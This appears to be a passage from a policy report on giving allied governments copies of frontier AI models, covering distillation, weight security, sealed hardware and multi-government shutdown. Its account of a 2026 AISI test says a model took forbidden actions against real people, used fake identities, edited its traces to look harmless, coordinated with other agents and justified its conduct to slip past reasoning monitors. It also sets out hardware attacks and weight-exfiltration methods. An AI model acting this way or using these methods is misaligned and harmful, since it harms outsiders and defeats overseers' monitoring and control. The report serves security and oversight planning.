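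Anthropic then reported a still larger campaign in a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes. The company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A developer that watched accounts one at a time would probably see nothing odd, so it has to look for similar questions across thousands of accounts.

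In September, American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. Their joint advisory, covered in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, said that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 of them. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who is making the requests.

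The evidence that the querying happened is stronger than the evidence of what the companies gained from it. Anthropic traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5's answers in Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) describes how researchers quickly objected that there was little evidence for this claim. The June suspension also left Moonshot a few weeks at most to query Fable 5 before releasing Kimi K3.

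Distillation is still a much smaller loss than theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that even Kratsios doubted whether distilled models' abilities would hold up over time. A developer that discovers distillation can close the accounts and protect whatever has not yet been extracted. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model at once and can distil from it without anyone counting the queries. The law offers less help against distillation, however, because export controls did not cover it as of June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026).

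Giving an ally a hosted account adds almost no distillation risk if the model is on public sale, because a hostile laboratory can already reach it through thousands of other accounts. A restricted model such as Mythos 5 has few accounts, so a spy might try to take over any one of them. But the developer can watch such a small number closely, and it can agree a daily query limit with each ally.

### Data centres in the Gulf

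Companies sometimes put frontier models abroad for commercial reasons, without any government asking for a copy. The best-known sites are in the United Arab Emirates, a US partner but not a treaty ally. In late 2024, American policy researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre there that the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft.

G42 and Microsoft told the visitors that the site's security matched American commercial standards. CSIS's account of the visit, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, calls this plausible but says the group could not fully verify it. The Emirati government paid for some delegates' travel and accommodation but did not fund the research. CSIS also says that standard data-centre security, including at American sites, deals with privacy and cybercrime and may not stop a full attack by a state such as China. A site with only that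 much protection would be below SL4 by RAND's definitions.

The visit also showed how hard it is to vet a custodian's suppliers and owners. G42 said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. But e&, the state telecoms company that owned 40 per cent of Khazna as of 2021, signed an energy efficiency agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that extends to data centres. This does not prove that China has a means of access, but it does mean that a supplier of model weights has to investigate the custodian's shareholders as well as its equipment.

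The Emirates also illustrate RAND's warning about host states. CSIS cites reporting in Wired on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a company the government controlled. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter. G42 has, however, published a safety policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares with those of eleven other developers. A partner can check G42's practices against the policy, but publication is no evidence that the company follows it.

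Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four risks of building abroad: theft, foreign jurisdiction, dependence on the host and physical attack. It opens with the Iranian drone strikes of 1 March 2026, which damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Iranian state media said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The paper introduces a longer project and doesn't estimate how likely each risk is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google sells data-centre services overseas.

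A physical attack mainly threatens the service. A drone can destroy chips that take months to replace, but the developer can reload the weights from another copy. An attack could still lead to theft indirectly, because firefighters and repair crews enter rooms that were closed to them, and engineers may move the model to another country in a hurry, leaving the weights with a new custodian who has had little vetting. The damage to three facilities in one wave of strikes also suggests that sites in the same region don't fail independently. Brookings doubts that hardening or air defences can reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, and notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a building's physical safety.

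Brookings warns that local law could compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and that a host country could use expensive American data centres as leverage in a dispute. That leverage may be why a country wants to host them, since it makes the supplier slower to cut off access. A close ally is less likely than most hosts to abuse it, but even close allies' legal and intelligence frameworks don't always fit American interests.

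### When an ally guards the copy better

An ally could guard the weights at least as well as the developer. RAND's requirements for SL5, such as a completely isolated network and constant supervision of everyone inside, resemble what a signals intelligence agency already does for its most secret material. A commercial developer has to serve millions of customers over the internet, and RAND thought off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Thiergart leaves open whether a company could keep serving customers at all at SL5. An allied agency with 200 users on an isolated network has a much easier task.

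Only some sites have this advantage. The agency's security may be excellent while a health ministry in the same government uses old software and relies on outside contractors. The Prime and Snowden cases also showed that an insider can take secrets even from an agency with strict vetting.

Even an excellent custodian normally adds some risk, because the developer keeps its own copy. If the developer's yearly risk is 2 per cent and the ally's is 0.5 per cent, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 2.5 per cent. To lower the total, the ally would have to make the developer's copy safer. Its intelligence service could warn of planned thefts, for instance, or its specialists could test the developer's defences. Cutting the developer's risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent would offset the ally's 0.5 per cent almost exactly.

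## Technical controls on a copy held by another state

The risk of an allied site losing the weights depends on both its guards and the machine that holds the copy. A supplier can encrypt the weights so that they are readable only inside chips designed to keep out even their operators. This makes theft much harder for a hacker on the network, but it mostly just delays a government that owns the building where the chips are kept.

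### How a sealed copy starts up

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model on a computer whose owner the developer doesn't trust. A sealed copy in an allied ministry could start up in four steps:

1. **Encryption.** Before the weights leave its building, the developer encrypts them with a data key. The ally can keep the encrypted files on ordinary disks, because they are useless without that key.
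2. **Attestation.** When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the hash together with a new public key that the software has just created.
3. **Key release.** A key server checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved programs. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the data key with the new public key, so that only the approved program can open it.
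4. **Decryption in protected memory.** The program decrypts the weights and loads them into the processors. The hardware should stop everyone else, including the machine's administrator, from reading that memory.

The ally can protect its queries in the same way. An official's computer checks the attestation report and encrypts each question so that only the approved program can read it. This hides the question from both the supplier's technicians and the ally's own administrators.

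If the ally runs the key server and only software rules protect it, the ally can get the key. To prevent this, the developer can run the server itself or put it inside the protected hardware, which RAND's top two security levels effectively require. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. The developer also has to remove old programs from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, pass the attestation check and receive the key.

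The encrypted files need guarding too, since a thief can store them until somebody breaks the encryption. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 make this more plausible. Attestation may also need new cryptography. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the protected-memory system in AMD's server chips, the chips sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, an older method that a large quantum computer could break.

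Some machines also respond to tampering. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers Gemini on a disconnected server that holds the model only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Its chief executive, Driggers, says in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that a machine that detects interference shuts down and marks itself, and that the customer then has to send it back. This is the seller's account of its own product. A false alarm or a power cut would also stop the model, so an ally that depends on such a machine needs a spare, backup power and a quick way to reload the weights.

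### The cost in speed

Protected memory can slow a model only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured inference was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with protection on. Standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed, mainly because of settings that engineers can change. The calculations barely slowed, and the slowdown came from encrypting the commands sent to the chips and the data that passed between them.

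A ministry that would otherwise need 100 servers would have to buy about three more with a 3 per cent loss, and about 67 more with a 40 per cent loss. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower, which matters to an ally that wants to fine-tune the model inside the sealed environment.

The authors work at Confidential.ai and measured only speed, assuming that the protection works. They also didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Lambda runs Kimi K3 on 16 chips, or two servers of the kind the authors tested, so a model of that size could slow down more than they measured.

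### Permission that expires

A supplier can design the sealed program to stop unless it receives a new signed permission in time. Google Cloud already does this with the connected version of Gemini, which runs on the customer's own hardware. If the machine loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, it shuts down until contact returns. The documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far behind the frontier of December 2026.

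The length of each permission determines both how long the ally can work offline and how long it can keep using the model after the supplier stops renewing. If a submarine must be able to spend 90 days at sea and renews its permission every 30 days in port, each permission has to last 120 days, because the crew may sail just before a renewal is due. The supplier would then have to accept that the submarine could use the model for up to 120 days after a cut-off. Google's 30-minute permission might suit an office with two internet connections, but it would be too short for a bunker that could lose its connection for longer.

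Renewal doesn't require a network, because a courier can bring a signed file of a few kilobytes on a disk. But an isolated machine also needs a clock that the ally can't turn back, even though the ally controls the power supply and any outside time signal. The designer could put a battery-powered clock inside the sealed hardware, or count answers instead of days. An allowance of 10 million answers would last 2,000 officials 100 days at 50 queries each a day. In a crisis, when they would need the model most, they would use up the allowance much faster.

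An expiry date restrains an ally only while the weights stay inside the sealed system. Anyone who extracts them can run them with other software that does not enforce the date.

### Attacks by people with physical access

In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham broke the memory protection of Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than €50. The attack requires only limited physical access to the server's motherboard and leaves no trace. The researchers named data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible routes for an attack. They don't expect an easy fix, because the weakness is in the hardware.

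In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract the secret key behind an Intel machine's attestation reports. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With the key, an attacker can forge a valid report for software running without protection. The team also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs outside protected memory. A key server that relied on these reports alone could therefore send the data key to an ordinary computer.

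Intel has indicated that it can't correct the fault in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that fixing it requires a hardware change. A supplier would have to wait for redesigned processors and then replace the machines it had already sent abroad.

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop attacks of this kind. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design protects against a host company that misuses its control of the software, but assumes the company will not physically attack the chip. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose customers if it stole their data, but poor for a sealed copy abroad, where the building's owner is the party the seal is meant to keep out.

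Researchers also disagree about how well AI chips protect weights in their own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted both in that memory and on the links between chips. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that existing protection mainly covers data in motion, and that an attacker may still be able to reconstruct a model from the weights in the chip's memory. A supplier should establish how well the exact chip it plans to ship protects weights in memory.

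Unlike the university teams, a government can also take months, use a national laboratory, and legally order employees to help and keep quiet. The coded locks on nuclear weapons were vulnerable to a foreign power for the same reasons.

Delay is still useful if it lasts longer than the model's lead. But a laboratory that needs a year to break into the first machine won't need another year for the next model if it arrives on the same hardware, so the supplier can count on a long delay only once for each generation of chips.

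### Location checks

A supplier can estimate how far away a machine is by timing its reply to a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the machine is at most about 100t kilometres away by cable. The ally can make the machine seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

Timing a machine's replies to a server gives only a rough location. If the machine replies to a server in Warsaw within four milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of that server, an area that includes the Russian city of Kaliningrad. The check also works only over a network, and if somebody has extracted the machine's secret key, another computer in the same area could reply in its place.

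A list of approved processors is probably more useful. The supplier records the identity of each processor before delivery, and the key server refuses all others. This would stop an attacker from using a key taken from another machine, but it wouldn't help if the ally opened one of the listed machines. Google Cloud asks customers for hardware identification details before it supplies the connected version of Gemini, and those details could support such a list.

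According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain services began introducing location checks and lists of approved processors after learning of the attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses how to prove which data centre a protected machine is running in. These measures help guard against someone moving a machine to a third country, but they reveal little about what the host government does, because its own laboratory may be near the data centre.

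### Limits on outgoing data

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so a thief could copy the whole model in about 37 minutes. If the site lets out only one gigabyte a day, copying it would take 2,800 days, or more than seven and a half years.

Ordinary text answers fit easily within that limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 10,000 officials need 0.3 gigabytes a day. Adding one image each raises the total to about 15 gigabytes, and half an hour of speech each raises it to about 300 gigabytes. A limit high enough to allow that much speech would also let a thief copy out the whole model in nine days. The site can avoid this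 by sending only text from the model's servers and converting it to speech on a separate machine. AI agents that write code all day may also produce far more than ten pages per user, so the two sides should measure real use before they set the limit.

Compressing a model's weights leaves a thief less data to copy. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model from 16 bits per weight to about 1.15 and then retrained it briefly. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 2.8-terabyte model would shrink to 0.4 terabytes. The score of a larger model in the study fell further, from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at 2.26 bits per weight, but that model got much less retraining. The team expects very large models to compress better than small ones but did not fully test this.

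If filters block everything except normal-looking answers, a thief who controls the server has to hide the weights inside those answers. Brown and colleagues assume that at most about a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this further. A separate server reruns the model on the same question with the same random numbers and flags answers the model was unlikely to produce. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity for hidden data, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold.

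The table below applies these figures to the example. Its last row assumes that the checking method works as well on a model almost a hundred times larger than any the researchers tested.

| Outgoing data | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes | Time if compressed to 0.4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 37 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,800 days | 400 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day, a tenth usable | 77 years | 11 years |
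| 1 gigabyte a day, 0.5 per cent usable | about 1,500 years | about 220 years |

Checking every answer takes less computing power than writing it, because a model can process a finished text in one pass. Based on the researchers' estimate of the speed difference, the checks might need a tenth to a third as much computing as the answers. The checking server also has to read every question, so an ally with secret work will want it in its own building, running software that both sides have approved.

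Limits on outgoing data also have to cover the encrypted weights. A typical data key is only 32 bytes long, so it would pass through any of these limits immediately, and an ally that can freely copy the encrypted weights needs only that key to decrypt them. A government that controls the building can also carry out a disk without using the network. Outgoing-data limits therefore protect an ally's copy well against foreign hackers, but hardly at all against the ally itself.

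### Marks that identify a leaked copy

The supplier can make tiny changes to each custodian's weights that don't noticeably affect the answers. If a copy appears online, the pattern of changes shows which custodian it came from. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit mark, long enough to record a time and a place, in one layer of a small model. Embedding it took about a tenth of a second on one Nvidia chip, and they could still read the whole mark after fine-tuning the model. They didn't test whether somebody could remove it on purpose, as a capable intelligence service would certainly try to do.

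A mark is useful only if the supplier can examine the stolen weights, and a spy agency that runs them in secret will never publish them. A model distilled from the stolen copy has different weights and probably wouldn't carry the mark.

Marks can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. A mark identifies the copy but not the thief, who might have stolen Poland's copy from the developer before delivery. To make the evidence fair to both sides, the developer could delete its own version of each marked copy after delivery and deposit a record of the marks with someone both governments trust. The two sides also need to record a separate fingerprint for each marked copy. Otherwise an ally that compares its weights with the version the developer tested will find a mismatch and may suspect tampering.

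### What the controls do against a host government

| Control | Effect on a government that owns the building | Main cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and key release | Delays | A secure key server and its staff | In commercial use |
| Attestation | Reveals changed software, unless the government can forge reports | Software that both sides can audit | In commercial use |
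| Protected memory | Delays | 1–3% of inference speed, or up to 40% if badly configured | In commercial use |
| Tamper response | Deters casual attempts, delays skilled ones | Spare machines and false alarms | Offered by at least one seller |
| Expiring permission | Deters use after a cut-off while the seal holds | Stoppages when renewal fails | In use for connected Gemini |
| Location check | Reveals a machine moved far away | A network link and nearby servers | Some blockchain services |
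| Outgoing-data limit | Barely delays the host, though it delays hackers | Restrictions on images and speech; extra computing for checks | Limits need only ordinary equipment; answer-checking is research |
| Copy mark | Reveals whose copy leaked, if it surfaces | Very little computing | Research |

Companies already sell the main parts of a sealed copy. Nvidia promotes its protected containers as a defence against infrastructure owners stealing the weights. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists two Singaporean government agencies besides HTX among the early adopters of Google's on-premises service. But these products are for customers with a commercial contract, and their existence is no evidence that they would withstand a state that wanted the weights.

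The risk of getting caught probably deters a government more than any protection built into a chip. The cheap attacks leave no trace in the machine's records, but they require someone to open the server. Cameras, numbered seals and the supplier's own guards make that hard to do secretly. Keeping two guards on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time staff once leave is included. That is a serious expense for a single room, but understaffing undermined American custody of nuclear weapons in Europe.

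### What the ally needs to inspect

A sealed copy puts a foreign machine inside the ally's secret network, and the ally's own engineers are not allowed to open it. The machine could contain a hidden channel that sends the ally's questions to the supplier, or a hidden way to disable it. An ally that accepts the seal should get inspection rights that let it rule out as much of this as possible.

The software is the easier part to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code of the program that handles the weights and the questions. But if only the supplier compiles that code into the working program, it could add something along the way. With a reproducible build, the ally compiles the same source code itself and checks that the result is identical to the supplier's. The program doesn't need to contain any secrets, so the supplier can show it to the ally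 without revealing the weights.

An outside audit can find faults that attestation misses. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a sealed system that Meta built to process users' messages. The auditors found that its attestation reports left out some of the machine's configuration data. An attacker could have used this gap to read messages while the reports still looked valid. Meta has since closed the gap. An ally should have the right to commission such audits before the system holding the weights goes into use and after each major update.

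Hardware is much harder to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's protection for AI chips, describes the system as proprietary, very complex and difficult to examine. An ally could still order ten identical servers with no weights or keys on them, have its engineers take apart two chosen at random, and use the other eight. If the supplier had altered all ten, inspecting one would be enough to find the alteration, provided the engineers could recognise it. If the supplier had altered only one, the ally would have a 20 per cent chance of picking it. The supplier may worry that this gives the ally's laboratory practice at opening the machines, but a government can usually buy the same servers anyway.

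The ally's best protection is to control the cables that connect the machine to the outside world. It can put its own equipment on the link and block everything except renewal messages, so that a hidden channel has nowhere to send data. The renewal messages can have a fixed length and a format that the ally can read. Cutting the link altogether is safer still, but it rules out the constant contact that Google's connected version requires. An ally with secret work will therefore want permissions that last for months, while the supplier will want them to expire quickly.

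## Oversight and shutdown when several governments hold copies

A developer that hosts a model can halt it for every user at once. But if five governments run copies, somebody has to contact all five, convince each that the danger is real, and rely on each to act. Even if a copy is sealed, an ally that controls the only cable to it can block an order to stop the model.

### Losses and gains as access deepens

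A developer that hosts a model can search its own records for misconduct by the model, though one search may miss some cases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

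If an ally had run the January test on its own copy, the ally would have held the transcripts. Anthropic could only have asked for them, and an ally with a classified network might well have refused.

The supplier also loses the incident reports it would use to fix its models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company will voluntarily disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. OpenAI released six reports of such cases with it. But a developer can disclose only the cases it knows about, so an agreement on copies would need to require the ally to report incidents, with a deadline and a definition of what counts as an incident. Otherwise the developer may train its next model without learning what went wrong with the last one.

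Both sides gain from independent testing. Ten governments and institutions, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to a network of official AI testers that completed its first joint guidance in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Most of this testing needs only hosted access with extra privileges, so its benefits are a much stronger argument for a right to test models than for a right to hold their weights.

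Copies abroad also weaken the American monopoly on a model. If only the United States can keep the model running, it can demand concessions from every government that relies on the model. Giving Britain a copy would free it from that pressure, but British officials still couldn't see how American agencies used the same model, and one more government could misuse it in secret.

### The July 2026 test at the AI Security Institute

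In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs, and the task in each run was to find a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

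In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

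AISI almost certainly had hosted access to the models. It ran the agents' tools on its own virtual machines and could turn off the filters as a trusted testing partner, but nothing suggests that it held either model's weights. The developers could therefore have cut off the models at any time, but it was AISI's own security staff who raised the alarm, on the morning of 28 July, after their general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

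The conduct had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Anthropic seems to have relied on AISI for at least some of its information about what happened, since it told Axios that it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

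Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and that AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

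AISI's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the summary of past work that the model had been using just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. With 16 such additions, it attacked in every sample, although when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

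The researchers acknowledge that an instruction might work better in the model's main prompt than in a summary. Even so, a ministry that runs its own copy should not rely on written rules alone to keep an agent within its task.

The team then tried eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, but Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3 per cent. A developer can move its hosted customers to a newer version, but an ally that keeps running its own copy of Mythos 5 also keeps the old behaviour. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually concluded that its tools were returning invented results.

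### What the incident means for other operators

An isolated network would have prevented this attack, because the model could not have reached the project. But an allied cyber unit may want an agent with internet access and no filters, for the same reason AISI did. The unit would then recreate the conditions of the test, perhaps without AISI's experience or its practice of publishing its mistakes.

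Monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning could miss the problem. Mythos 5 often explained, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the conduct, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it. The July alert came from network traffic, which the model's explanations could not disguise. An operator should therefore monitor outgoing network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning.

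Stopping one copy may also not be enough. During the July test, an agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Agents running in Warsaw and London could work together this way even if the two governments' systems were not connected. A stop order might have to cover the copies in both cities, and someone would have to clean up what the agents left on the public internet.

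The consequences of such an incident can last for months. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing only around the start of October, after it had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring tests live. A unit defending hospitals could not stop work for two months as a testing institute can, so an ally that plans to use a frontier model for such work needs a substitute ready before the first incident.

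### Who can stop the model

The table covers a deliberate stop. The times assume that the people concerned have already decided to act.

| Form | Who can stop the ally's use | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The developer | At once | Repairs that the ally has already made |
| Hosted in the supplier's country | The developer; the ally can stop its own jobs | Minutes to hours | Only the ally's other models |
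| Hosted on the ally's soil | The supplier's operators; the ally, by cutting the power | Minutes, if the operators are on site or connected | Only the ally's other models |
| Sealed copy | The ally at once; the supplier by refusing renewal | For the supplier, from minutes to months | The model, until its permission expires |
| Full copy | Only the ally | As fast as the ally chooses | Every copy and retrained version the ally leaves on |

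Under all of these arrangements, an ally can halt its own use but cannot stop the developer's copy. In July AISI could end its own runs but had no power to withdraw Mythos 5, which the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing by September. An ally that accepts a remote stop on its copy can reasonably ask for something in return, such as a right to have the developer investigate a serious finding within a fixed time.

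If a sealed copy needs a new permission every 30 days and the supplier decides to stop it at a random moment, it will run for another 15 days on average. A direct stop signal would be faster, but it needs a connection that the ally can cut. For an isolated copy, the quickest method is a phone call to someone in the building with the authority to switch it off.

### Safety stops and political cut-offs

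A safety stop halts a model because it is behaving dangerously or somebody is misusing it, while a political cut-off withdraws an ally's access for reasons of policy or leverage. A key that lapses unless the supplier renews it can enforce either, and a copy that can keep running after a political cut-off can also keep running after a safety stop. Suppliers and allies therefore disagree, with good reason on both sides, about how long a key should last before it needs renewal.

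Hardware cannot detect a supplier's reason for refusing a renewal. Even people had difficulty classifying the June suspension, because the government acted on a reported safety fault but barred only foreigners.

An agreement can at least make a political cut-off harder to disguise. One test is whether the supplier's own users also lose the model, since a fault that is dangerous in the ally's country is probably dangerous in the supplier's too. Some problems affect only the ally, such as a fault in a version it has retrained or a hijacked account in one of its ministries. In those cases, the agreement should require the supplier to show its evidence to a few of the ally's security-cleared engineers.

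In an emergency, the ally should stop running the model first and dispute the decision afterwards. The supplier could then have, for example, three days to justify the stop to a joint panel, and the model would restart if the panel was not persuaded. A cut-off for political reasons would still need advance notice. But if the supplier alone signs the renewals, it can ignore the panel and the notice period by refusing to sign, and the ally can only make a legal complaint.

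A developer's promise to challenge a suspension order in court adds a little protection, because it gives a government some reason to hesitate. According to RUSI, Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. But a court case could easily take longer than the June suspension, which lasted only 18 days.

The two sides can narrow the conflict by stopping only part of the service. A sealed program could require new permission every day for its riskiest functions, such as browsing the internet or running without filters, and every four months for answering questions. Mythos 5 could not have attacked the project in July without internet access. If the supplier withheld the daily permission, officials could still search and summarise their files.

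This would suit most ministries, but not a cyber unit, which depends on the functions that would stop first. For such a unit, the two governments have to decide which failure they fear more. If a rogue agent could do severe damage within hours, the supplier has a strong case for a short permission. If the unit protects a power grid during a war, a stop at the wrong moment could kill people, and the ally has the better case for a long permission.

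### Five custodians and a shared key

If each of five custodians has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping its copy in time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95^5, or 77 per cent. With two custodians it would be 90 per cent, and with ten about 60 per cent. For all five to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, each would need a chance of about 99 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure is an assumption and may be too high. A duty officer might not answer at night, a minister might doubt the warning, or a ship might be out of contact. The custodians would also not be fully independent. If all five relied on the same alert, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them stopped would be nearer to 95 per cent. Regular drills would improve the estimate, but slowly, because a custodian with a true success rate of only 86 per cent would still pass 20 drills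 in a row about one time in twenty.

Not every emergency requires all five to stop. If one ally's retraining has made its version dangerous, only that version has to be shut down. The 77 per cent figure applies when the fault is in the shared weights, or when agents at different sites could help each other.

Instead of relying on each custodian to act, the governments could make running the model depend on several of them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key s into n shares so that any m of them recover it. The person who splits the key picks random numbers a₁ to a₍m−1₎ and forms the curve

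f(x) = s + a₁x + … + a₍m−1₎x^(m−1),

using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Government i receives the value f(i). Any m points fix the curve and so reveal f(0), which is the key. With fewer points, every possible key remains equally likely. If m is 2, the curve is a straight line, and one point on a line does not show where it crosses the axis.

Any n − m + 1 governments can stop the model by withholding their shares, because that leaves only m − 1 shares and the model needs m to run. The last two columns of the table show the chance that at least that many governments refuse. The first of these columns assumes a real emergency, in which each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. The second assumes an ordinary year, in which each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing for reasons of its own.

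| Rule | Needed to run | Needed to stop | Stop succeeds in an emergency | Unwanted stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 99.997% | 2.3% |

Under the 2-of-5 rule, an ally that hosts a copy needs only one partner's agreement to keep it running. This protects the ally well against a political cut-off, since Washington would need three other governments to join it. But two governments that wanted to hide misuse could also keep the model running. The 4-of-5 rule makes a safety stop much easier, because any two governments can impose one. It also means Washington would need only one partner to cut off an ally, possibly one that depends on American troops.

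Governments' political decisions are less independent than assumed in the table. If three allies usually follow Washington, a 2-of-5 rule gives the fifth government much less protection than the 0.003 per cent figure implies. Which governments hold shares therefore matters as much as how many do. A group with more varied interests would be harder to pressure, but slower to agree that an emergency is real.

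The shares have to control each renewal, not just the first start. If the governments assemble the key once to unlock the weights, whoever assembled it can keep a copy and won't need the shares again. A related technique, threshold signing, avoids this because nobody ever holds the whole key. Each government signs the renewal message with its own share, and m partial signatures combine into one that the sealed machine accepts. Sharing authority this way changes who can stop the model but doesn't stop it any sooner, since if too few governments sign, the model can still run until its current permission expires.

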